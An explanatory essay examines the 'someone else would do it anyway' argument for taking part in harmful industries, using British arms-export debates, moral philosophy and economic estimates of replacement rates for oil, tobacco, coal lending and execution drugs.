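# The "someone else will do it anyway" argument for taking part in harmful industries

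## What does the argument say, and who has used it?

The replacement argument is the claim that taking part in a harmful activity is acceptable because someone else would otherwise do it. Employees, companies and governments use it, and philosophers have disputed it since at least 1975, when Jonathan Glover published a paper on it. Some of the clearest examples come from arms exports, because ministers have to defend those exports in public.

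In the summer of 2002 Tony Blair's government faced criticism for licensing British parts for American F-16 fighters bound for Israel. On 23 July, just after an F-16 had fired a missile into an apartment block in Gaza, the Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, told the House of Commons that Britain had taken a strategic decision to have a defence industry, and that such an industry must be free to export (Hansard, 2002). Two days later Blair gave a different reason. He said Britain could shut down its defence industry if it wanted to, but the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (Mirror, quoted in Butterflies and Wheels, *If I don't do it somebody else will*). In *Turning A Blind Eye*, the journalist Kurt Perry (2004) quotes another statement, in which Blair predicted that every other defence industry in the world would rush in to take Britain's place.

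In September 2014, police in Hong Kong fired tear gas at pro-democracy demonstrators, who found canisters in the street that came from the British company Chemring. Britain had approved tear-gas contracts for Hong Kong worth about $292,000 since 2010, according to IBTimes' *Hong Kong Protests*. Philip Hammond, then Foreign Secretary, defended the sales as legal. He also called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point", since the police could buy the same gas from the United States. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, by the political theorist James Christensen, uses this remark as its main modern example of the argument.

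In October 2016 the Opposition asked the government to suspend its support for the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen until someone had established whether the coalition was violating humanitarian law. Boris Johnson, Hammond's successor, replied that if Britain stopped selling arms, other western countries would rapidly fill the space, with "nothing like the same compunctions". "More importantly", he said, Britain would lose its moderating influence on the conflict (Hansard, 2016).

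### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the reasoning behind these statements has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If the participant refused, others would carry out the same activity in the same amount.
2. Those others would do at least as much harm in carrying it out.
3. So the victims would be no better off if the participant refused.
4. Taking part in a harmful activity is acceptable when refusing would leave the victims no better off.
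5. Therefore taking part is acceptable.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims, and premise 3 follows from them. Premise 4 is a moral claim, which market data cannot prove.

The factual half of the argument depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the firm had refused. Suppose a firm sells a police force 1,000 canisters of tear gas a year, and one canister in ten injures somebody, so the firm's gas injures 100 people. The harm added by the firm's choice is those 100 injuries minus the number that would have happened anyway. If rival firms would have sold the police 1,000 identical canisters, 100 people would still have been injured, and the firm has added no injuries. If the rivals could have supplied only 700, 70 people would have been injured, and the firm has added 30 injuries.

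The share of the withdrawn output that others end up supplying is the replacement rate: 1 in the first case, 0.7 in the second. Write *r* for that rate, *Q* for the quantity the firm sells, *h* for the harm each of its canisters does and *h′* for the harm each of the rivals' canisters does. Then:

added harm = *Q* × (*h* − *r* × *h′*)

When the result is negative, taking part reduces harm. The argument has three versions, each based on different assumptions about these quantities.

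### Three versions

Blair in 2002 and Hammond in 2014 relied on the no-difference version, which holds that taking part adds no harm because the same harm would happen anyway. If the rivals' goods are just as harmful, this is true only if the replacement rate is 1. At a rate of 0.95, taking part still adds five injuries in the example. Hammond pointed out only that Hong Kong's police *could* buy gas from America, which doesn't show that they would have bought as much of it there.

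This version is also limited because, even if it succeeds, it only removes an objection and doesn't give a reason to go ahead. Blair had given a reason eight days before his July remark, when he told the Commons that arms and related industries employed about 100,000 people and that halting all sales would devastate many people's jobs (Hansard, 2002).

Johnson's line about compunctions belongs to the lesser-harm version, on which taking part reduces harm because the replacement would be worse. This version can hold even if rivals would replace only some of the firm's sales. If rivals would supply only 700 canisters but theirs injured twice as many people per canister, there would be 140 injuries without the firm, and its sales would have prevented 40. At a replacement rate of 0.7, the rivals' gas has to be about 43 percent more harmful per canister before the firm's participation reduces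 harm.

This flexibility brings a heavier burden of proof. Johnson's argument works only if other western sellers were laxer and British strictness changed what happened in Yemen. A scrupulous exporter who ships the same bombs as an unscrupulous one has prevented nothing. He told the House that Britain ran one of the toughest control regimes in the world and tested each application for a clear risk of serious violations. But in 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled against the government over its Saudi licences. James Butler's *up in arms*, in the London Review of Books, reports from the judgment that the Ministry of Defence had deleted a column headed "IHL breach?" (for international humanitarian law) from its log of incidents in Yemen. This evidence weakens the claim that British care was worth much, though it doesn't prove that other sellers would have been just as careless.

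The point Johnson introduced with "more importantly" is the added-benefit version of the argument. On this version, the harm would happen anyway, and taking part brings money or influence that can do some good. Its defender has to show that the benefit is real and that it depends on taking part. If others would not fully replace the participant, the benefit must also outweigh the harm that taking part adds. Johnson offered some evidence of influence. After an air strike on a funeral hall in Sana'a on 8 October 2016, he raised Britain's concerns with the Saudi Foreign Minister and pressed for an investigation, and interim findings followed within a week. He did not show that the Saudis would have ignored Britain if it had sold them nothing.

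His two claims are also hard to reconcile. If other suppliers would rapidly take Britain's place, the Saudi government had little to fear from losing Britain as a supplier, and so less reason to listen to it. Britain's influence might have come from something other than the weapons, such as long acquaintance or shared intelligence, but then it might have continued after the sales ended.

### Outcomes and other considerations

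Moral theories disagree about premise 4. Consequentialism is the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, so the premise seems nearly obvious to a consequentialist. Consequentialists compare an act with its alternatives, and if acting and refusing lead to equally bad outcomes, they have no grounds to condemn the act. This is why the replacement argument tempts them. The essay at Butterflies and Wheels is mistaken in claiming that a consequentialist must condemn any act with a bad consequence, whatever other people would have done.

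The same essay has a better example. A group of young men comes across an old man on his own, and one of them is determined to rob him. If another member of the group does the robbing instead, hardly anyone would call that second man blameless, though the victim loses no more than he would have lost anyway. Non-consequentialist views can explain this verdict, because they add duties, rights or personal integrity to the list of things that matter. Many people who hold such views think it wrong to kill one innocent person in order to save two. And if producing a better outcome can be wrong, Christensen observes, then producing an equally bad one can be wrong too. (His own reply to the arms sellers stays within consequentialism: a sale can do "expressed harm", through the attitude towards them that victims reasonably see in it.)

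### What the seller knew

Christensen's most useful contribution to the factual half of the argument is to distinguish two uses of the no-difference version. A seller who uses it *retrospectively* claims that the sale was permissible because it made no difference. A seller who uses it *prospectively* claims that the evidence beforehand gave good reason to expect no difference. Sellers can make either claim after the sale. Hammond spoke after the gas had left Britain, but he may have meant that officials had reasonably judged, before approving the sale, that it would make no difference.

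In an invented case that Christensen calls "Evidence", a seller goes ahead with a weapons sale even though the available information strongly suggests that no other supplier is offering the same weapons in the same quantities or at the same price. It turns out that others were offering them, so the sale made no difference. Used retrospectively, the argument clears this seller. Christensen grants that the sale was permissible relative to the facts, but holds that it was impermissible relative to the evidence, because the seller took a serious risk with other people's lives.

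In "Ignorance", the sale makes no difference, and the evidence suggests that it won't, but the official who authorised it never looked at that evidence. The official still seems to have done something wrong. Christensen argues that a decent official ought to presume that a sale will make a difference, because people buy weapons in order to affect others and usually choose a supplier that offers something its competitors don't, such as a lower price. If the buyer is an oppressive or aggressive state, the official should presume that innocent people will be harmed. Evidence can overturn these presumptions, but an official who hasn't consulted any has no grounds for setting them aside.

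Consequentialists disagree about these cases. Those who judge acts by their actual results may conclude that neither seller did wrong, while those who judge how the agent reached the decision can conclude that both did. The dispute hardly matters to someone still deciding whether to sell, because the results aren't known yet and they can only judge how they are making the decision.

That form demands a good deal of homework. By Christensen's account it is not enough to know that other willing suppliers exist. The seller has to ask:

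- how much the buyer wants, of which products, and when;
- whether the other suppliers can meet that demand at that time;
- whether their governments might refuse or revoke the export licences;
- what price they are charging.

Price is the factor sellers are most likely to overlook. Suppose Britain and the United States both offer weapons to Bahrain, and Britain's are cheaper. If the Bahraini government buys from Britain, it saves money that it may spend on more weapons. In that case, Britain has added to the harm, even though an American firm was ready to fill the order.

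The British government could not answer such questions about Hong Kong. In October 2014, weeks after Hammond's remark, the minister Matt Hancock was asked in Parliament for the value of the past year's tear-gas exports to the territory. He replied, in *Riot Control Weapons* (Hancock 2014), that his department had no data on actual exports, only on the licences it had granted. In July 2015 the government issued an open licence that let a British firm sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas, CS hand grenades and other riot-control equipment. Christensen argues that a government that does not know how much it has exported cannot plausibly claim to know that the sales are unlikely to matter. It lacks a value for *Q* in the formula above, even before *r* is considered.

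Ministers have also made the opposite argument to Hammond's when it suited their case. In September 2024 the government suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, but exempted parts for the F-35 fighter aircraft unless they were identifiably on their way to Israel. It reasoned that Britain was the sole supplier of many components the aircraft cannot operate without, including ejection seats, and that stopping exports would disrupt the whole international programme. The High Court judges Males and Steyn (2025) set out this reasoning when they refused to let a legal challenge to the exemption proceed. So premise 1 can be plausible for one product and plainly false for another, even within one country's arms trade.

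### Workers, firms and states

People other than ministers have also used the argument, including defenders of the slave trade and of arms transfers to apartheid South Africa. Economists call it the "replacement logic", and *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) collects examples involving people with much less power. A citizen who wants an illegal permit has to find only one official who takes bribes, so each official can reason that a colleague will accept any bribe he turns down. Racing cyclists who dislike doping assume that their rivals dope. Suppliers of harmful goods say that the market would get the goods without them, and their customers tell themselves that someone else would buy them. In the most extreme example, several German doctors who had selected prisoners for the gas chambers at Auschwitz said, when interviewed decades later, that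 the machinery would have gone on without them.

Andrew Fastow, chief financial officer of the American energy company Enron from 1998 to 2001, has both stated the argument and rejected it. He played a central part in hiding Enron's losses and later received a six-year prison sentence. In an interview published in 2016, he said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He compared the excuse to defending a murder by saying that someone else would have committed it.

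Fastow conceded the factual premises but denied the moral one. He may have conceded too much, since a successor might have hidden less, been less skilled at hiding it, or worried more about prison. His case leaves open how much of the fraud Enron would have managed without him and what sort of person would have replaced him. Even if someone just as able would have carried out all of it, whether that makes Fastow any less guilty is a separate question.

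## When one seller leaves a market, how much of its output do others replace?

Ministers who warn that other suppliers would take Britain's place rarely say how much of the business those suppliers would take. Economists can estimate this share for goods that trade at a market price, and they have done most of this work on oil. When a company or government shuts an oil field, producers elsewhere pump part of the missing oil. Economists call this "leakage", and the leakage rate is the same as the replacement rate.

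### How rivals and buyers divide the gap

Suppose oil producers sell 100,000 barrels a day in total, and one that sells 900 shuts its wells. At the old price, buyers still want 100,000 barrels, but the remaining producers offer only 99,100, so buyers bid up the price. At the higher price, some rivals find it profitable to pump more, and some buyers drive less or buy more efficient cars. The price stops rising when the extra supply and the reduced demand together equal the missing 900 barrels.

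How much of the gap each side closes depends on how strongly it responds to the price. Elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price rises by one percent. Suppose the elasticity of supply is 0.6 and the elasticity of demand is −0.3, which is negative because buyers want less as the price rises. If the price rises by one percent, rivals supply 0.6 percent more, or about 600 barrels, and buyers cut back by 0.3 percent, or 300 barrels. Together, these changes just close the 900-barrel gap. Rivals have replaced two thirds of the lost oil, and nobody produces or burns the other third.

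The same steps work for any numbers. Write *M* for the size of the whole market, *p* for the proportional rise in price, *S* for the elasticity of supply and *D* for the elasticity of demand without its minus sign. Rivals add *M* × *p* × *S*, and buyers give up *M* × *p* × *D*. The replacement rate is the rivals' part of the total:

*r* = *S* / (*S* + *D*)

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derive this formula for the world oil market in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*. They assume that the closed field was profitable, since an unprofitable one would have shut anyway.

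*M* and *p* have dropped out, so the rate is the same for any seller that is small compared with the market. If a producer with a millionth of the world's oil leaves, the price changes too little for any driver to notice. But the change reaches every buyer in the world, and on average their tiny responses reduce total consumption by a third of that producer's output.

If the rivals' goods are as harmful as the seller's own, the previous section's formula for added harm becomes *Q* × *h* × *D* / (*S* + *D*). The producer in the example then adds the harm of 300 barrels a day rather than 900.

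### When replacement is complete

The no-difference version of the argument requires a replacement rate of 1, and the formula gives that rate in only two situations. The first is perfectly elastic supply, where rivals can produce any additional amount at the same price, so the price doesn't rise and buyers have no reason to cut back. The second is perfectly inelastic demand, where buyers will pay any price to get the same quantity. The rate is zero if rivals cannot produce any more or if buyers will drop the product at the slightest increase in price. If the two elasticities are the same size, rivals replace half of the lost output.

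Prest and colleagues think full replacement is implausible for oil. It would require either perfectly elastic supply, so that changes in demand never moved the oil price, or perfectly inelastic demand, so that no motorist ever responded to changes in the price.

Other products come closer to full replacement. A tear gas factory can probably make another thousand canisters at about the same cost each, and a police force that wants them would probably still buy them at a slightly higher price. Philip Hammond's remark about Hong Kong may therefore have been closer to the truth than the same remark about oil would be.

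It is also possible to get a rate close to 1 by assuming it. The US Interior Department uses a model called MarketSim to predict what will happen if it opens public land or waters to drilling. According to The Regulatory Review's *Yes, Curbing U.S. Fossil Fuel Extraction Does Reduce Climate Pollution* (2021), the department claimed under three presidents that major projects would barely change total emissions, or would even lower them. In one of these assessments it had assumed that a smaller world supply would leave consumption abroad unaffected. (A federal appeals court found fault with this in 2020.)

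The formula shows how much such an assumption can change the estimate. *D* is an average over all buyers, weighted by how much each consumes. Suppose that foreigners buy 80 percent of the oil in the example above. Treating their demand as fixed lowers *D* from 0.3 to 0.06 and raises the estimated replacement rate from 67 to 91 percent.

### When a new seller arrives

The same derivation applies when a producer enters the market, which adds as much harm as leaving would remove. If a new producer brings 900 barrels a day to the same market, the price falls by one percent, existing producers cut back by 600 barrels, and buyers consume 300 more. The claim that others would have supplied the newcomer's oil anyway is therefore true of two thirds of it.

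Christensen points out that a cheaper seller may leave a regime with money for more weapons. A new arms firm can have the same effect even if the regime never buys from it, because other firms have to lower their prices to compete.

The best-known estimate of an entry effect concerns Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline from the Canadian oil sands to the United States. *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* (Erickson and Lazarus, 2014) used a simple model of supply and price. According to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute, where Erickson and Lazarus worked, each extra barrel produced because of the pipeline would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels, so other producers would cut back by only 0.4. DeSmog gave the possible total increase in its headline, *Keystone XL Could Boost Global Oil Consumption By 500K Barrels A Day* (2014).

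Erickson and Lazarus estimated that the Keystone XL pipeline would add between almost nothing and 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year to emissions. The State Department's range had been 1 to 27 million tonnes, because it had left out the effect on the oil price. The low end of the new range applies if the pipeline leads to no extra production, for instance because the same oil would have travelled by another route. The pipeline's effect therefore depended both on whether other pipelines or trains would have carried the Canadian oil and on whether other countries' oil would have taken its place. After the energy analyst Michael Levi criticised the paper, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) defended it as an attempt to fill a gap and acknowledged "deep uncertainties" in any such estimate.

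### Estimates for oil and gas

Nobody can observe the replacement rate for oil directly. If a well in New Mexico closes and a producer on another continent pumps more in response, no record connects the two. Researchers have to estimate the elasticities and put them into a formula or a larger model.

Prest and colleagues collected the elasticities that other economists had published. They preferred long-run values, since buyers and producers can do little to adjust within a few months. They halved estimates of the demand elasticity for petrol, because crude oil makes up only about half of the price at the pump. The 21 demand estimates averaged −0.33, and the nine supply estimates averaged 0.42. The replacement rate is then 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.33), or 56 percent.

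The team's demand elasticities run from −0.12 to −0.53 and its supply elasticities from 0.25 to 0.55. Pairing the extremes gives replacement rates as low as 32 percent and as high as 82 percent. The team discarded two demand estimates close to zero and one very large one as implausible. With the smaller of the two near-zero estimates, −0.04, and the average supply elasticity, rivals would replace 91 percent of the lost output. The evidence on supply is weaker than the evidence on demand, because there are so few studies that the team also accepted figures from simulation models.

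To see what this variation meant for the climate, Prest and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo analysis, repeating the calculation many times with elasticities drawn at random from their two lists and emissions figures from a database of 586 oil and gas fields. On average, rivals replaced 57 percent of the oil withdrawn. An average barrel causes about 520 kilograms of emissions from the well to the exhaust pipe, and keeping one off the market prevented about 220 kilograms, with a 95 percent range of 30 to 450.

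Emissions fell in nearly 99 percent of the 1.53 million simulations, but the simulations could never have produced full replacement, because the formula gives a replacement rate below 1 for any pair of elasticities from the two lists. Emissions could rise only when the replacement oil was dirtier than the oil it replaced. The evidence against full replacement comes from the 21 demand studies, all of which found that buyers use less oil when its price rises.

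The Keystone estimate of 40 percent and this one of 57 percent differ because they imply different responses to price. If existing producers cut output by only 0.4 barrels for each new barrel, buyers must be about one and a half times as responsive to price as producers. In the averages of Prest and colleagues, producers are more responsive than buyers. Neither difference would look large to an economist, given how much the individual studies disagree. But both estimates are far below the 100 percent that the no-difference version of the argument requires.

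Estimates also differ because researchers make different assumptions about future climate policy and energy supplies, as studies of American public land show. The federal government leases land and seabed to companies that extract coal, oil and gas. In the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Phasing out U.S. federal fossil fuel leases could yield real climate benefits*, Erickson and Lazarus estimate that ending this leasing could cut carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 by as little as 4 million tonnes or as much as 210 million. The low figure is for a scenario in which the United States and other countries do little else about climate change, so other fossil fuels replace most of the lost production. For the high figure, they assume that renewable energy is cheap and fossil fuel supplies are shrinking.

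That fifty-fold range shows that the replacement rate depends on circumstances as well as on the product. It varies with what buyers can switch to and what other producers are free to do, and both depend on policy. A country that stops extracting while all others continue achieves the smallest net reduction for the output it gives up, and it will also hear the replacement argument most often in that situation.

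Cheaper alternatives can lower or raise the replacement rate. Prest and colleagues point out that electric cars make oil demand more responsive to price, which lowers the rate. But electric cars also reduce total demand for oil, and the market may then settle at a price where producers are more responsive too, which raises the rate.

Brian Prest of Resources for the Future, a research institute, has also modelled federal leasing. His *Supply-Side Reforms to Oil and Gas Production on Federal Lands* finds that a ban on new leases would cut emissions, even after other producers replaced some of the lost output, by about a quarter of what the government had projected for the Clean Power Plan, Barack Obama's programme for power stations. Prest has also studied the effect of expanding leasing. The institute's *How Much Would Expanding Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Carbon Emissions?*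 reports that leasing ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 million acres a year under Donald Trump in the fiscal years 2017 to 2020, and from 75,000 to 249,000 under Joe Biden in the next three. Its *How Would More Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Emissions?* estimates that a leasing boom would add about 1.2 billion tonnes to global emissions, with a likely range of 0.6 to 2.1 billion. These totals also come from models, but all the models show emissions falling when leasing is restricted and rising when it is expanded.

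### Cigarettes after CVS

In September 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in all of its more than 7,800 shops, a month earlier than announced. Its withdrawal was closer to an experiment than anything in the oil market. It was also a hard test for anyone who doubts the replacement argument, because cigarettes were on sale almost everywhere and smokers could easily buy them elsewhere. In California alone, some 40,000 retailers sold tobacco, according to *Why California retailers stop selling tobacco products* (McDaniel and Malone, 2011).

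Bonnie Herzog, an analyst at Wells Fargo, predicted that other shops would replace all of CVS's tobacco sales. In Convenience Store News' *CVS to End Tobacco Sales in October*, she said the decision would have no impact on manufacturers, since smokers would "simply go to other retailers" such as convenience stores, dollar stores and tobacco shops. The formula gives the same answer, because any of these shops can sell another packet at the price it already charges, which makes supply almost perfectly elastic.

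In *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017) used two sets of data to study cigarette purchases after CVS stopped selling tobacco. One came from a panel of households that scanned everything they bought. Of the 8,952 households that had bought cigarettes in the three months before CVS stopped selling them, 185 had bought them only at CVS. Over the following year, these households were 38 percent more likely to go six months without buying cigarettes than households that had never bought them at CVS (95 percent confidence interval: 6 to 81 percent).

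The CVS-only households were unusual smokers. More than two thirds had bought cigarettes in just one of the three months, and their median purchase was four packs, compared with ten for households that shopped elsewhere. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but the estimate is rough because only 58 of these households stopped buying. The 453 households that had used both CVS and other shops were no more likely to stop than anyone else. Most evidently kept buying cigarettes at the other shops they already used.

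For the second comparison, the team used monthly sales from all the main kinds of shop. They compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15 percent of the market with the three states in their data that had no CVS pharmacies (Colorado, Oregon and Washington). The records covered 32 months before the change and eight months after it, and the researchers adjusted for the season, cigarette taxes and each state's spending on tobacco control. Sales in the CVS states fell gradually relative to the comparison states. The monthly shortfall grew by 0.14 packs per smoker each month, which added up to about five packs per smoker over the eight months. In total, the 13 states sold 95 million fewer packs, a one percent reduction.

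How much of CVS's business other shops replaced depends on its market share in the 13 states. The company estimated that it had held 1.5 to 2 percent of the national tobacco market, according to Fox News' *CVS says its ban on cigarette sales has reduced smoking* (2015). If its share was the same in those states, a one percent fall in cigarette sales means that others replaced only a third to a half of what it had sold. But the researchers picked the states because CVS was strong there, so its share may have been higher. If it was 4 percent, others replaced three quarters.

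Even this rough calculation may be unreliable. Five packs per smoker looks too large for a one percent fall. Someone who smokes 14 cigarettes a day smokes about 170 packs in eight months, and five packs is 3 percent of that, which is more than CVS's entire national share. The sales data covered pharmacies, food shops, big-box and dollar stores, convenience stores and petrol stations, but the list does not include the specialist tobacco shops that Herzog had mentioned, so the data may have missed some replacement sales. CVS also paid for the study and employed all its authors at the time.

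Independent researchers have found smaller effects. *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers* (Phillips, Ahern and colleagues, 2022) used a government survey of 13,814 smokers in metropolitan areas. Daily smokers, who made up more than three quarters of the sample, showed no significant change. Occasional smokers smoked less, by about 0.4 cigarettes per smoking day where CVS was strongest. If daily smokers did not change, total smoking fell by less than one percent even in those places. As a check, the team repeated the analysis with Rite Aid, a rival chain that kept selling tobacco, and found no effect.

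*Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (Ali, Neff and colleagues, 2020) found that attempts to quit smoking rose by 2.2 percent in counties with many CVS shops, compared with counties that had none. It found no effect in rural areas and no shift from daily to occasional smoking.

Herzog was therefore mostly right. A committed smoker who can't buy cigarettes in one shop will buy them in another, so the replacement rate for such a widely sold product seems to be high. It was probably still below 1 because some people buy cigarettes on impulse, an effect separate from price. Phillips and colleagues cite surveys in which 11 to 30 percent of cigarette purchases were unplanned. Someone who came in for toothpaste and saw no cigarettes behind the till might not look for them elsewhere.

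### What the formula leaves out

The CVS case shows that the derivation assumes buyers' wants exist independently of the sellers. Some sellers create part of their own demand through advertising, displays or convenience, and that part may disappear when they leave. Tobacco companies' annual spending on promotion in shops rose from $5.4 billion in 1998 to $9.8 billion in 2008, according to *Consumer perceptions of the sale of tobacco products in pharmacies and grocery stores*. The increase doesn't prove that promotion created smokers, since a company may advertise just to win customers from its competitors. A seller whose advertising does bring new customers into the market adds more harm than the formula implies. CVS also ran a large campaign against smoking when it withdrew, which may have caused some of the decline.

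A seller's size also matters if it is large enough to move the price substantially. If a producer with 30 percent of the market leaves and the elasticities stay at 0.6 and −0.3 throughout, the price rises by almost half. Rivals replace about 63 percent of the lost output instead of 67 percent, because fewer of them are left to respond. They will replace less if their factories or oil fields reach capacity.

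When a market has a cartel or quotas, others can replace all of the lost output or none of it. An oil cartel that defends a target price will pump enough to bring the price back down, so buyers don't cut back and replacement is complete. If its members stick to fixed output quotas instead, they replace nothing. Prest and colleagues cite evidence that OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, responds to price about twice as strongly as the average producer, at least in the short run. When a government caps the total catch of fish, a boat owner who stops fishing and sells his share of the quota leaves the catch unchanged, while one who keeps his share unused reduces the catch by that full amount.

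The replacement rate can also rise or fall over time. Over several years new firms can enter and old ones can expand, so supply becomes more elastic and the rate rises, perhaps close to 1 for anything that many firms know how to make. But buyers also adapt over those years, which lowers the rate. Most versions of the theory of exhaustible resources that Harold Hotelling published in 1931 imply a long-run replacement rate of zero. In these versions, owners eventually extract everything they have, and a higher price only makes them do so sooner, so an owner who leaves oil in the ground for good reduces total extraction by that full amount. Prest and colleagues reject the theory because the evidence for it is weak and because cheap alternatives may leave a lot of oil in the ground forever.

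The formula also counts only the product in question, not its substitutes. A driver who switches from petrol to an electric car still causes emissions at the power station, which Prest and colleagues put at roughly a quarter as much per mile on the American grid. Correcting for this changes their result only slightly. For other products, the substitute might be as harmful as the original, and the harm would then continue even if sales of the original fell.

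Finally, a company can leave a market without reducing supply. The oil estimates apply to a producer that shuts its wells. If a producer instead sells its wells to a competitor that pumps the same oil, the replacement rate is 1 whatever the elasticities are.

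## Which participants are hard to replace?

The formula for the replacement rate fits a market with many producers, each of which supplies a little more when the price rises a little. It fails when only a few others can do the work. In 2010 Hospira was the only American producer of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that states used to make prisoners unconscious during executions. When Hospira could no longer make the drug, a higher price could not increase American production.

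An elasticity of supply is of little use in a case like this. It averages the small responses of many firms, while the outcome here depends on whether one or two particular firms exist, what they can make and how soon. Supply may not change at all when the price doubles, and then recover completely once a rival finishes its factory. Estimating the replacement rate therefore requires looking at each possible replacement.

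### What a rival may lack

Rivals may not know how to make the product. Factories all over the world make rifles, and most rifles are comparable. But by 2022 only three countries had built fifth-generation fighters, the most advanced combat aircraft in service, according to an article cited in the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023). A buyer that loses one of these suppliers has at most two others to turn to, however much it is willing to pay.

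Other firms may know how to replace a supplier but lack permission to do it. Hospira stopped making thiopental because it couldn't get the active ingredient. The Death Penalty Information Center's *National Shortage of Drug for Lethal Injections Leads to Stays of Execution* pointed out that any new source of the ingredient would also need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The government can remove this kind of barrier whenever it wants.

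Capital is scarce when a project needs a large sum before it earns anything. A coal-fired power station usually runs for decades, but its owner has to pay for it at the start. A company with all the necessary engineers can't build one if nobody will lend it the money.

Even where there are many lenders, one can't always replace another, because lending depends on trust. A bank that has financed a mining company for ten years has seen its accounts in good times and bad. A new bank has to learn all this, and until it does, it may charge more or refuse the loan.

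Finally, a participant may control a bottleneck, something that all its rivals need. The number of rivals then makes no difference. For example, another country may be eager to sell the F-35 but can't deliver one without the plane's British ejection seat.

### The value of a delay

Rivals eventually fill most of these gaps by building factories, obtaining licences and getting to know new customers. But a refusal can still prevent harm in the meantime.

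Suppose the firm whose 1,000 canisters of tear gas injure 100 people a year refuses to sell to the police. Its only possible rival needs two years to build a factory, and then sells them just as much. Over ten years, tear gas injures 800 people instead of 1,000, so the refusal prevents 200 injuries, even though injuries return to 100 a year from the third year on.

If rivals need *d* years to catch up and then supply a share *f* of the old quantity, the average replacement rate over *T* years is:

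*r* = *f* × (1 − *d* / *T*)

In the example, *f* is 1 and the rate is 0.8. If the rival's gas costs more and the police buy 10 percent less of it, *f* is 0.9, the rate falls to 0.72, and the refusal prevents 280 injuries.

The replacement rate depends heavily on the period chosen. If no one replaces the seller for two years and replacement is complete after that, the rate is 0 over two years and 0.96 over fifty, but his refusal prevents 200 injuries either way. A seller who says that others would replace him "in the long run" may be right about the rate and still be responsible for those 200 injuries.

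Delay works differently when the harm can happen only once. Postponing an execution by two years gives the prisoner two more years of life, and then the state kills him anyway unless something changes in the meantime. Sometimes it does. Berger (2020), in *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate*, counted ten states that had abolished the death penalty in the previous 13 years, which left 28 that still had it. That is a little over 2 percent of the remaining states each year. In an average state, then, a two-year delay gives a chance of 4 or 5 percent that abolition comes before the execution. (Abolition doesn't always spare people already on death row, but a prisoner may also win an appeal or receive clemency.)

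### Banks that stopped lending to coal companies

Between 2014 and 2021, 82 banks announced limits on their financing of coal. Many economists expected such policies to achieve little, because coal companies could get money from other banks instead. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) tested this expectation on 486 companies that together produce about three quarters of the world's coal.

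The policies differed so much that counting them would have been misleading. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee therefore listed 14 kinds of financing, such as a loan to a new customer for a new power station, and recorded which ones each bank would refuse and from what year. They defined a policy's strength as the share of the 14 it prohibited. The Japanese bank MUFG scored 0.14 for refusing to finance new coal power stations and mines that remove mountaintops. Barclays scored 0.93 because it also refused to finance expansions of existing sites and set a timetable for dropping companies that earn much of their revenue from coal.

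Next they measured how exposed each coal company was to bank policies. They looked up which banks had financed it from 2009 to 2013 and averaged the strength of those banks' later policies, giving more weight to the banks that had provided more money. The companies chose these banks before the policies existed, so a heavily exposed company had mostly been unlucky in its choice.

A company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher borrowed about 20 percent less per year, after Green and Vallee allowed for its size and for trends in its country. The difference was about 36 percent for smaller companies and too small to distinguish from zero for large ones. Kevin Ball, chief financial officer of the mining company Whitehaven Coal, said in 2020 that its banking relationships were strong. By 2023 he said it was "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to attract outside funding.

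The companies' total borrowing fell, which would not have happened if other lenders had filled the gap. Green and Vallee found no sign that exposed companies formed relationships with new banks that had no coal policy, or that they raised more money by selling shares. They may have missed some replacement lending, because several banks often share a loan and the records don't always show how they divided it. An existing lender could therefore have taken over part of a departing bank's share without the change being recorded. But the companies' long-term debt also fell, which makes it unlikely that unrecorded lending replaced most of the money.

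The policies seem to have affected power stations too. After 2015, a coal-fired unit whose owner had one standard deviation of exposure was 41 percent more likely to close in a given year than one whose owner had none. This pattern did not exist before 2015. However, borrowing fell clearly only among mining companies. Power companies borrowed almost as much as before, and Green and Vallee suggest that they raised money for cleaner projects, which many of the policies allow. Banks may therefore have pushed these companies out of coal without leaving them short of money.

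In the 2024 draft, Green and Vallee estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of emissions from coal power stations. The published version, *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, puts the figure at 0.62 gigatons. In the draft, they had not counted emissions from whatever replaced the lost coal power, and they warned that the net effect might be only half as large. Some of the pollution was therefore replaced by other power stations, even where no other bank took over the lending.

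The results also come from a mass withdrawal. The banks that adopted policies had provided 60 percent of the coal industry's debt, so a company that lost its lender had fewer others to turn to. Green and Vallee contrast this with Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department put pressure on banks that served certain controversial industries. Only a few banks were involved, and a study by Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues found that the companies they dropped replaced all the credit elsewhere. If one bank left coal while all the others stayed, the result would probably be closer to Choke Point's.

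The environmental group Urgewald and its partners calculated in *Three Years After Glasgow* (2025) that commercial banks had provided more than $385 billion to coal companies in three years, and that the amount was rising again. This is compatible with the findings of Green and Vallee, who compared more exposed companies with less exposed ones, but it suggests that many lenders are still willing to fund coal and that some of the gaps may close.

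### Drug makers and American executions

The Los Angeles Times' *Demise of a death drug* (2011) reported that Hospira had planned to move thiopental production to Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted an assurance that nobody would use the drug for capital punishment. Hospira gave up the product because it could not give that assurance, not in order to stop executions.

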